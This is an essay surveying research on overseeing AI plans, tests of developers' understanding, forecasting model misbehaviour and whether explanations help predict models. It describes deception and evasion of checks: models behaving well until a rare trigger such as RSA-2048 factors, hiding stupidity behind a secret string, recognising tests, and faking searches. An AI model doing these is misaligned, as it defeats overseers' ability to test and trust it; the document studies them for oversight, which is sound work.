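The rule becomes clearer if the overseer accepts a plan only when the AI knows nothing relevant about it that she doesn't. Consequences that nobody knows about no longer count against a plan, which deals with Christiano's objection that every action has some, and she still rejects the sabotaged detector. But this version is much harder to apply than Dai's, because the pharmacist has to find out what the AI knows, not just examine her own understanding. Another participant in the discussion described an AI that looks for plans that serve a hidden goal but also seem good to the overseer,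 and attaches a normal explanation to each, so the pharmacist would think she understood them all.

### Rewarding explanations

If the pharmacist needs to know what the AI knows, she could reward it for telling her. Christiano raised the possibility of training an AI to maximise the sum of two scores, one for how good its action seems to the overseer and one for how much she learns about the action from its explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the scores conflict whenever a good explanation would lower her opinion of the action. The AI then tends either to take actions that are easy to explain but not necessarily good, or to take ones that seem good and withhold the explanation.

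Suppose the pharmacist gives the reordering scheme 8 points as a plan and 0 for its explanation, because the AI can't explain its forecasting in terms she can follow. She gives the supplier switch 6 as a plan and 3 for a clear explanation. The AI earns more by proposing the supplier switch, although she thinks it is the worse plan. The account takeover might get 10 as a plan if she thinks only about stock, but 1 once she hears about the credentials. An honest explanation would then earn the AI 3 points but lose it 9.

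Saunders proposes that the overseer learn from the AI's explanations. She scores each action before reading its explanation, using what earlier explanations have taught her, and she rewards an explanation only for new information. The first time the AI proposes the takeover and explains it, the action and the explanation both get high scores. The next time, both get low scores. Each proposal is a separate training episode, so the AI loses nothing in that episode by being candid.

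He admits that training would be harder, because each type of explanation earns a high reward only once. An AI might also learn to use a trick before learning to explain it, and nobody could detect the trick in the meantime. The method also does not help with tricks that the AI can't explain in a way that carries over to similar cases.

It would be wise not to carry out the proposals during this training, since the first example of each trick earns a high score. The method also depends on the AI having no goal beyond the current episode. A deceptively aligned AI has such a goal, so it would have a reason not to reveal tricks it might use later.

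### Mechanistic estimation

If the pharmacist can't find out what the AI knows, she may rely on its track record. Christiano discusses when this is reasonable, using the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who reached many of his results by intuition. If all of his claims that you can check are true, you can reasonably trust some that you can't, provided that "his intuitions are true" was more plausible to begin with than "his intuitions are true just where I can check them". This inference fails for a system that gives true answers to earn trust it plans to exploit later. You would have to know what is going on inside such a system to spot it.

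The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate how AI systems behave without relying on track records. Its researchers call an estimate *mechanistic* if it doesn't rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a model does well on 100 random inputs, they may not assume that it does well on average. The same rule applies to the model's parts, so they may not assume that two artificial neurons generally rise and fall together because they did so 100 times.

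One of them illustrates the idea with whole numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about 1.07 billion. What share of them has an even number of prime factors? Let λ(*i*) be +1 if the number *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If *S* is the average of λ over all the numbers, the share is (1 + *S*)/2. The usual method is to pick *m* numbers at random and use

*S* ≈ (1/*m*) × (sum of λ over the numbers picked).

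Suppose you pick 1,000 numbers, and 520 of them have an even number of prime factors. The sum is 520 − 480 = 40, so the estimate of *S* is 0.04 and the estimated share is 52%.

A mechanistic estimate can start from the presumption that λ is +1 about half the time, and that its value for one number tells you nothing about its value for another. Before you check any numbers, *S* is therefore 0. Each number you check counts only for itself, so

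*S* ≈ (1/2³⁰) × (sum of λ over the numbers picked).

With the same 1,000 numbers, the share comes out at 50.000002%. You have learned about those 1,000 numbers and nothing about the other billion.

This estimate could be badly wrong if the presumption is wrong. Mathematicians have proved that λ is +1 about half the time, but they haven't proved that its values are independent in the way the estimate needs. ARC thinks that a presumption like this fails only for a structural reason, and that someone who finds the reason can add it to the estimate as "advice".

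By this standard, after seeing 500 harmless supplier switches, the pharmacist has learned only about those 500 switches. To estimate how often the AI would propose something catastrophic, she would need facts about the algorithm it has learned. ARC hopes to learn such facts by watching a model during training and noting each structure as it forms. ARC could then estimate the rate of catastrophic behaviour even if no test had produced an example.

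ARC is a long way from doing this. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, more efficiently than sampling does. But the inputs have to follow a bell curve, and the accuracy is an average over many settings of the weights, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular trained network. The same researcher says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

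Mechanistic estimation requires stricter evidence than the other kinds of understanding, but the pharmacist could have a sound estimate that the AI proposes a catastrophic plan once in ten million and still be unable to explain any of its orders. ARC has a separate idea, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, for telling when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to the same researcher, nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

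### Testing the person who decides

The person who approves an AI's use may not understand the facts about it, even when those facts are available. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has proposed evaluations of how well developers understand their own models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing the understanding of the person who decides whether to deploy a system. That person usually relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that this is no longer true, because people now work under time pressure and AI can produce documents that look coherent whether or not anyone understands them.

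They borrow their account of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Roughly, understanding a topic means being committed to a connected body of information that is based on fact and supports non-trivial inferences. The information may include "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but true enough for the purpose. The pharmacist may understand the reordering scheme well enough if she thinks of it as a separate forecast for each ward, even if the AI's actual calculation combines the wards.

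Under the proposal, the decision-maker writes a *Personal Understanding Statement*, in which she claims that she understands enough to make the decision. She has to show that she grasps the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why she is making this decision rather than some other one. For each of these, she gives evidence of five abilities. If the hospital were deciding whether to let its AI place orders, an examiner might ask the pharmacist questions like these about the safety argument:

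| Ability | Question |
|---|---|
| Reason | Why does it follow from the login's permissions that the AI can't change the account credentials? |
| Explain | How would you put the safety argument to a ward manager in your own words? |
| Predict | What happens to the argument if the AI also gets access to a supplier's system? |
| Challenge | How could the evidence look this good if the AI were misaligned? |
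| Revise | What would have to change before you let the AI order without a countersignature? |

"Predict" here means answering a what-if question about the safety argument, so someone could predict well in this sense without being able to forecast any of the AI's orders.

The decision-maker doesn't have to understand everything herself. For each part of the case, she states whether she can reconstruct it or is trusting someone else who can, and she has to justify any such trust. She also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand and notes whether her decision depends on it. For example, she doesn't need to know how a certain test of the AI works if only the result matters. But if her decision depends on something she doesn't understand, she has to learn it or find someone she has good reason to trust. Otherwise, she should treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

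Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and on the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests for every ability but had not yet tried taking them, so it is unclear whether people who pass would make better decisions.

Christiano points out that every action has consequences we don't understand. The register offers a practical response, because the pharmacist can go ahead despite a gap if she has good reason to think it doesn't matter. However, she can only list the gaps she notices. Barrett and colleagues suggest looking for more by going through every claim in the case with a fixed list of prompts and treating any lingering unease as a reason to investigate. This could well turn up an assumption that everyone forgot to check, but it is less likely to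 reveal something that a capable AI is trying to hide.

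## How could a developer be tested on predicting its model?

An examiner who asks someone to explain a safety argument has to judge how good the explanation is. A forecast of the model's behavior is easier to mark, because the examiner can run the model and see whether the forecast was right. Alex Turner and Alan Chan have each designed a test of AI developers that uses such forecasts.

Both tests measure how well a developer knows its model in general, so the head pharmacist can't use either to decide whether to accept a particular plan. But the results could affect how much she trusts the AI that proposes it. If the developer can't predict how its model will handle a few hundred ordinary requests, she has little reason to believe the developer when it says the model would never take over her purchasing accounts.

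### Forecasting the next word

Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who writes in a personal capacity, set out his test in June 2023 in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* It relies on the way language models write. They produce one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word, and at each step they calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The developer has to forecast those probabilities:

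1. The government supplies a varied set of prompts that the developer hasn't seen. One might be "In the year 2042, humans finally".
2. For each prompt, the developer's staff write down how likely the model is to continue with each token. They might give "unlocked" 4% and "achieved" 1.5%.
3. They may not run the model. They may use other AIs to help only if they could pass the same test on those AIs.
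4. The government compares the forecasts with the model's real probabilities.
5. The developer passes if its average error is below a fixed limit.

Turner wants to measure the error in logarithms of probabilities but doesn't give a formula. The usual one adds up *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all the tokens, where *p* is the model's probability for a token and *q* is the forecast. Suppose only three tokens are possible:

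| Next token | Model's probability | Good forecast | Uniform forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlocked | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.333 |
| achieved | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.333 |
| learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.333 |
| **Loss** | | **0.027 nats** | **0.30 nats** |

The good forecast's loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.108 − 0.081 + 0, or about 0.027. The uniform forecast, which someone who knew nothing might make, has a loss of about 0.30. These losses are in *nats*, units of information based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A loss of 0.027 nats means the forecast's probability for the token the model picked was typically about 3% lower than the model's own probability. A loss of 0.30 nats means it was typically about 26% lower.

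A perfect forecast has a loss of zero, and forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. Confident mistakes produce large losses. If the staff had given "unlocked" a probability of 0.001 and "achieved" 0.9, their loss would have been about 4.3 nats.

This test would be very hard to pass. Turner thought developers probably couldn't pass it without serious effort, even for a tiny model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters. The largest models have many thousands of times as many parameters. He anticipated the objection that nobody could train new frontier models for a long time, and answered "Good." But he worried that people might fail the test even if they understood a model deeply, which was one reason he didn't lobby for it as it stood. He suggested the government could start with a generous limit and tighten it over time.

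The staff would have to make only a few hundred forecasts to win approval for a model that could then run millions of times. But passing would not show that the model is safe. Turner agreed with a reader that a developer could pass by correctly predicting that its model will cause harm.

### Forecasting evaluation results

Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) deals with much coarser forecasts. Developers already run evaluations to find out what a model can do or tends to do, and Chan wants to know whether they can tell from the results how the model will behave in other situations.

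In his main example, a developer applies for permission to release a model and submits its own evaluations, which might test whether the model can help people make certain chemical weapons. The regulator then builds a new set of evaluations of the same kind but with more varied inputs, perhaps involving other weapons. It puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they can't run the new evaluations, and gives them a detailed description of each one. The staff predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task. Finally, the regulator compares their predictions with what the model does.

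If the staff do little better than chance, the regulator has reason to trust the developer's safety claims less. It could ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer predicts better.

The score expected by chance isn't always obvious. If a model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, someone who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computation its training used.

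The control group might do quite well. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 forecast benchmark scores from written descriptions of the benchmark and the set-up, without seeing any results, and was off by an average of 14.6 points on a 100-point scale. Asking the model about itself may not help the developer beat the control group. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw the exact questions before forecasting their own behaviour, but a baseline that never consulted the model still did better.

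Regulators might also want to penalise developers more for underestimating a dangerous ability than for overestimating it, since underestimating is usually worse. But developers would then have an incentive to overestimate everything. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind the forecasts, or penalising developers that consistently overestimate.

He isn't sure the test is worth running. A developer that doubts its evaluations could run more of them instead. If the model also appears safe in those, it may not matter much that nobody predicted the results.

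### Passing without understanding

Evan Hubinger had criticised prediction tests a few months before Turner proposed his. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), he argues that regulators should assess whether developers understand what sort of model they got and why, and should demand more understanding as models become more capable. He worries that a deceptively aligned model would easily pass tests that only examine its behaviour. But he admits that nobody knows how a developer could prove that it understands its model. He considers forecasting as one method, but doubts that it requires the right kind of understanding.

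Language models learn mostly by predicting text from the web, so a person can often guess how a model will continue a sentence just by knowing a lot about web text. Turner replied that this knowledge would reduce forecasters' error only to a certain point, and that they would have to start understanding the model to reduce it further. In the three-token example, knowledge of web text might reduce the loss from 0.30 to 0.10 nats, and meeting a limit of 0.03 would then require more than that knowledge. The test works only if some limit is low enough to require understanding but high enough that someone can meet it, and nobody knows whether such a limit exists.

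Hubinger also pointed out that a developer could train a second, similar model and see what it does. The developer might then forecast its own model very well without learning why either model behaves as it does. Turner's rule about helpers forbids this, since the developer couldn't predict the second model by hand. Another reader found a possible loophole in the rule. A neural network consists of simple operations, such as multiplying by a table of numbers, that a person can predict individually. A developer might therefore claim that each operation is a permitted helper and rebuild the whole model out of them. Turner's discussion with Hubinger suggests closing the loophole by making developers predict what their helpers do in combination.

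Developers could also change the model to make the test easier to pass. One reader imagined training the model to rely more on simple statistics about which word tends to follow which, just enough that a forecast based on those statistics would pass. Turner thought this would noticeably damage the model's performance.

### A betrayal that no test can trigger

Even a developer that follows the rules can only make forecasts about cases that somebody can test. Hubinger sees no good reason to think that success in those cases carries over to the most important case, in which the model betrays its users.

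He asked Turner to imagine a superintelligent AI with a hidden goal, which predicts web text only because doing so serves that goal for now. The forecasters could treat it as an almost perfect predictor of web text, and their forecasts would be as good as anyone's, but they would go wrong once the AI saw a good opportunity to defect.

Testers may be unable to fake that opportunity. Hubinger refers to RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A model could behave well until it sees the two primes. It could easily check them by multiplying, but no tester could put them in a prompt.

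Simple rarity is enough to defeat the test, even without such a clever trigger. Suppose a model departs from its usual behaviour on 1 input in 100,000. The chance that a test of 1,000 random prompts contains none of those inputs is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.99.

The test therefore misses the departure about 99% of the time. The government would need about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one such input, and the developer's staff would have to forecast the model's response to every prompt.

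Even if the departure turns up, averaging can hide it. A terrible forecast that loses 10 nats on one prompt adds only 0.01 nats to the staff's average loss over 1,000 prompts, which is less than the good forecast in the table lost. In a follow-up comment, Hubinger said that a test of understanding should rest on worst-case guarantees instead of averages.

The trigger might also be something that a random sample would never include. A reader suggested that a developer could train its model to be very stupid unless the prompt begins with a secret string. The government wouldn't know the string, so it would test only the stupid version. The reader compared this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. Turner said this trick concerned him. The developer would know the trigger in this case, but if a deceptively aligned model had one, even the developer might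 not know it.

Turner doubted that training would produce a model that waits for something like the factors of RSA-2048, though he agreed that the test would miss some bad models that could exist in principle. He also suspected that a model's exact probabilities reveal a lot about its inner workings. If so, people who learn to forecast them precisely will have worked out an important part of how the model operates. But he conceded that many algorithms could produce the same probabilities within the permitted error, and that 200 correct forecasts might not show which one the model uses.

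He suggested a harder test, in which developers predict what the model will do after someone alters the activity inside its network. Knowledge of web text wouldn't help them. This would be closer to testing whether they have a mechanistic account of the model, though it still wouldn't show what the model does when it sees a trigger nobody has thought of.

### Why Turner withdrew the proposal

Turner originally said that passing his test would be sufficient for deploying a powerful language model. He gave up that claim on 26 June 2023, after the exchange with Hubinger, and recommended the test as one evaluation among several. He also wrote that governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely.

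On 26 March 2024, Turner withdrew his endorsement altogether because he had realised that he did not believe in deceptive alignment. Hubinger's objection was instead that the test was too weak to deal with a deceptively aligned model.

Turner's disbelief did not extend to systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. He had excluded them three weeks earlier in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), where he argued that just scaling up networks, training them on text and then adding light training on human feedback would not plausibly produce a scheming model. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on tasks that reward it for outcomes, until it learns to pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though he didn't think it would obviously end in disaster.

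Another participant put the chance that the lighter training would produce a schemer at about 5%, and doubted that "light" still described the training of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Turner's reason for dropping the test is therefore weaker for models trained heavily on outcomes.

### Forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave

Forecasts could still be useful for ordinary misbehaviour that a model isn't trying to hide. Nobody seems to have published a trial of Turner's test, but researchers at OpenAI have tried something fairly similar to Chan's.

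Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about its use of tools. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Their forecast for each kind of misbehaviour was the share of these replies that contained it. They registered forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards to reflect a better simulation, but did not look at the real results until they had registered the revised forecasts.

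Turner would not have allowed this, because the forecasters ran the model. Their method can succeed even if they don't know why GPT-5.4 misbehaves, as long as the simulated conversations are realistic. OpenAI was also testing its own method on its own model, and no regulator set the questions.

The forecasts did not clearly beat the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. They were more useful for large changes, and were closer in eight of the 11 cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

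The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blame this mainly on differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company has started using the method in its pre-release safety reviews.

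The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies. They audited about 700,000 replies after the release and found no new kind. However, they had assumed only that the audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times. A model that departs from its usual behaviour on 1 input in 100,000 would do so about seven times in 700,000 replies, so an audit of this size could miss it.

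A model that can recognise a test may not need a rare trigger to behave differently in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. If Chan's regulator used traditional evaluations, a developer might pass by learning only how its model behaves when it recognises a test.

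A developer can sometimes forecast failures too rare to show up in a test. A prompt that gets a refusal every time someone tries it may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each prompt in a small test and studied how the highest chance grows with the number of prompts.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.034% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.25% chance. If *p* is the chance, −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1.1%, and the worst in 100,000 about 3.4%.

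Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They assumed that the prompts people send after release resemble those in the test. The method also requires the risk to rise gradually from one prompt to the next. If a model has almost no chance of betraying anyone until it sees one particular string, the small test shows no trend to extrapolate.

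## How well do people and weaker models predict AI behaviour?

OpenAI's researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave across a very large number of conversations, but an overseer who approves plans one at a time needs to know what the model will do in each case. Researchers study this kind of prediction with *simulation* experiments, in which an observer predicts a model's output and the researchers then run the model to check the prediction.

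In *forward simulation*, the observer sees an input and predicts the model's output, sometimes after studying earlier examples of its behaviour. This is the closest experimental match for prediction in advance. In *counterfactual simulation*, the observer sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, a pharmacist who has seen the ordering software double the saline order in June might have to predict what it will order if the town moves its marathon to September. The method comes from Hase and Bansal (2020) and Chen and colleagues (2023).

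Most of these experiments test whether an explanation helps the observer. A high score with the explanation doesn't show that, because she might have done just as well without it. She could guess that a small change to the input won't matter, or work out a sensible answer herself and assume the model will agree. The researchers therefore collect predictions with and without the explanation and subtract. If the pharmacist gets 70 of 100 predictions right without the explanation and 79 right with it,

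gain = 79% − 70% = 9 percentage points.

If she had started at 90%, a gain of nine points would have been much more impressive, because she had only ten mistakes left to correct. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (79 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 0.30.

The explanation has reduced her mistakes by 30%. This is a net figure, so it may have corrected 14 predictions and made five correct ones wrong. A negative gain means the explanation caused more mistakes than it corrected.

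### Twenty-eight students predict GPT-4

In January 2026, Hong and Roth reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations gave people little help. They asked 28 student volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes/no questions. The students saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" They rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they could also read GPT-4's explanation.

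The students' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be luck. But they became much surer of their predictions, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38. If the pharmacist reacts to explanations the same way, she will approve more plans without being much better at telling which ones to approve.

The explanations helped when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the altered question. They helped less when the altered question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. The students did worst when the altered question overturned an assumption in the original, such as by asking what would happen if France had a president instead of a king. They got 36% of these right without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

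Explanations seemed to help models far more. Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. The average gain was about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the students always had to choose. Here is one of the comparisons, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations:

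| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it was willing to answer | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct when it answered | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Correct overall | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The overall gain was 33 points, mostly because the model guessed more often. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only four points. The model judges' predictions also matched the students' only about 60% of the time, so a model judge's score isn't a safe estimate of how well people would do.

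### Frontier models explain themselves

The best evidence that explanations help predict a model's behaviour comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In a typical pair, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. The predictor then has to say what the model will decide about another patient, whose profile differs in at most two features.

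The five predictors included GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-32B, and the models they predicted included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Weaker models were therefore often predicting stronger ones, as a trusted weaker model would have to do for the pharmacist. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

Averages hide some very misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A predictor who believed the explanation would have expected it to carry on again. Across the ten models with reported rates, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations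 led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was highest for the smallest model, but GPT-5.2's was still 7.7%.

The normalised gain was also only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases. Some of the remaining mistakes are unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The gain from its explanations was 35.6%, so they left out much that could have helped.

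The form of the explanation matters too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had GPT-5 mini predict how three small open models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages, using 1,204 pairs of questions. Justifications that the models wrote after answering raised its accuracy by about three to four points. Step-by-step reasoning that they wrote before answering raised it by 18 to 24 points. (A later section asks whether such reasoning will stay readable.)

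But much of that reasoning would help anyone answer questions about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points to GPT-5 mini's score when predicting Llama 3, and an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no founding date for an Office of Eastern Medicine. That fact was about the passage, and a careful reader could have noticed it without any explanation.

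Fluent writing didn't make up for missing information. GPT-5 mini gained about 10 to 17 points from a stiff template that quoted the sentence with the most influence on the model's answer, but only about two points when another model turned the most influential evidence into smoother prose.

### Explanations that hurt strong predictors

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) found that an explanation can help a weak predictor but hurt a strong one. The study covered unexpected behaviour, mostly in real conversations.

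In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only one of 30. The names apparently misled the model, because the function doesn't use the two numbers as a maximum and a minimum.

The predictor in this experiment sees the conversation and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, and judges whether the claim is true. The researchers count a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. They discard the cases in between.

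Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than Gemma 3 27B, judged about 73% of 1,294 such claims correctly from the conversation alone. Giving it tools that read Gemma's internal activity did not help. Two of the tools made another predictor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, noticeably worse at judging the claims.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested explanations from two other models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on five predictors ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. The two models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions. They next trained the models on tens of thousands of detailed explanations, which listed the causes of a behaviour and the experiments that supported them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse.

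Karvonen and colleagues think this happened because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. If advice is right 65% of the time, a predictor that is right 55% of the time by itself will do better by always following it, but one that is right 75% of the time will do worse. The stronger predictor should ignore the advice when its own judgement is better, but it can't always identify those cases.

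Similarly, the AI's explanations might improve the predictions of the pharmacist's trusted model but make her own worse, because she already knows the hospital well. She would have to test herself with and without them to find out.

Karvonen and colleagues' results probably differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A patient's profile contains only a few features, and a model that weighs age heavily for one patient is likely to do so for the next, so an explanation that mentions age helps the predictor with both. Karvonen and colleagues looked for strange behaviour, which might depend on one odd phrase in a long conversation that the model may not identify when it explains itself.

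In another of their examples, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and one of its reasoning traces included the explanation that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 attempts. Anyone who relied on the model's plausible explanation would have wrongly predicted that the order of the list didn't matter.

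Training can produce very helpful explanations in a narrower setting. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model's explanations of which requests it would refuse, raising their normalised gain from −0.09 to 0.81. A model may be able to state its policy on harmful requests in a sentence or two, but it can't describe every odd habit it has picked up that briefly.

### High scores without explanations

A predictor may also score highly while learning very little from the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this using forward simulation in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They had language models guess how a simpler model would classify a text, such as whether it would label the subject of a short biography as a dentist, a physician or a surgeon.

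Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, some predictors still scored above 70% on several datasets. This is surprisingly high, because the researchers had chosen test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them. A predictor that always gave the true answer would match the classifier only 50% of the time. To reach 70%, it has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes as well:

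0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The predictors had no examples or explanations from which to learn about those mistakes. They apparently classified the biographies themselves and made many of the same mistakes. If a biography reads like a physician's but describes a surgeon, both models may well label it "physician".

Explanations slightly improved the accuracy of three of the four predictors and made the fourth worse. Predictors did well even with poor explanations. One method explained the classifier's use of "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Predictors averaged 71.2% with both methods. Explanations made the clearest difference when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as admiration, approval and caring.

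Researchers can try to stop predictors from doing the task themselves by replacing the class names with labels like "Class_1". But Poché and colleagues found that simply telling predictors what a label meant, such as that Class_1 was "surgeon", then worked better than any of the real explanations, even though it gave no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend always comparing explanations with a baseline of this kind, and testing predictors on more of the cases in which the model makes mistakes.

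This matters when the hospital chooses a trusted model to predict its AI's plans. If both models learned from similar data, the weaker one may predict most plans correctly by assuming the AI will do what it would do itself. It could score very well on supplier switches and still be useless for predicting the account takeover. A better test would include many cases in which the AI did something the weaker model would not have done.

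### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

If the pharmacist can't predict the AI, she could ask it to predict itself. This would be worthwhile if the AI has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outsider can't get from its behaviour. If it doesn't, a trusted weaker model that studied the AI's records might predict it just as well.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known evidence that models have privileged access to facts about their own behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether it would complete a series with an odd or an even number. They trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new datasets, Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behaviour.

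They also trained a self-predicting model further to change its behaviour, without telling it anything about the change. Its self-predictions followed its new behaviour instead of the old. But the models had needed special training to predict themselves this well. Before that training, they did no better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. The models also struggled to predict properties of long outputs, such as a story.

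Llama's advantage might have another explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may behave differently, which would make it hard for either to predict the other even if neither can introspect. A fairer test would compare a model with another that has almost exactly the same knowledge. When models in that study judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own underlying probabilities no better than those of very similar models.

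*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar finding, that models predicted other models better the more similar they were, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves. The paper attributes the fact that models predict themselves best to the concepts each has learned, and not necessarily to awareness of its own processing.

In later work, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The model's own explanation helped the predictors more, but the difference in normalised gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitutes still produced normalised gains of around 30%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation.

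Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then trained both on the same number about Llama. In each case, the other model predicted as well as the one being predicted. Another group had found an advantage with the same two models in a narrower test, where the models had to say whether a hint in the prompt had changed their answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it might appear on varied tasks only after more training.

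*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen priorities. The priorities the models later reported correlated with the ones they actually used, at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the training couldn't guess the priorities. The trained models might have observed their own decision-making or stored a fact about their preferences during training. That difference matters for the theory of introspection, but the pharmacist could use an accurate report either way.

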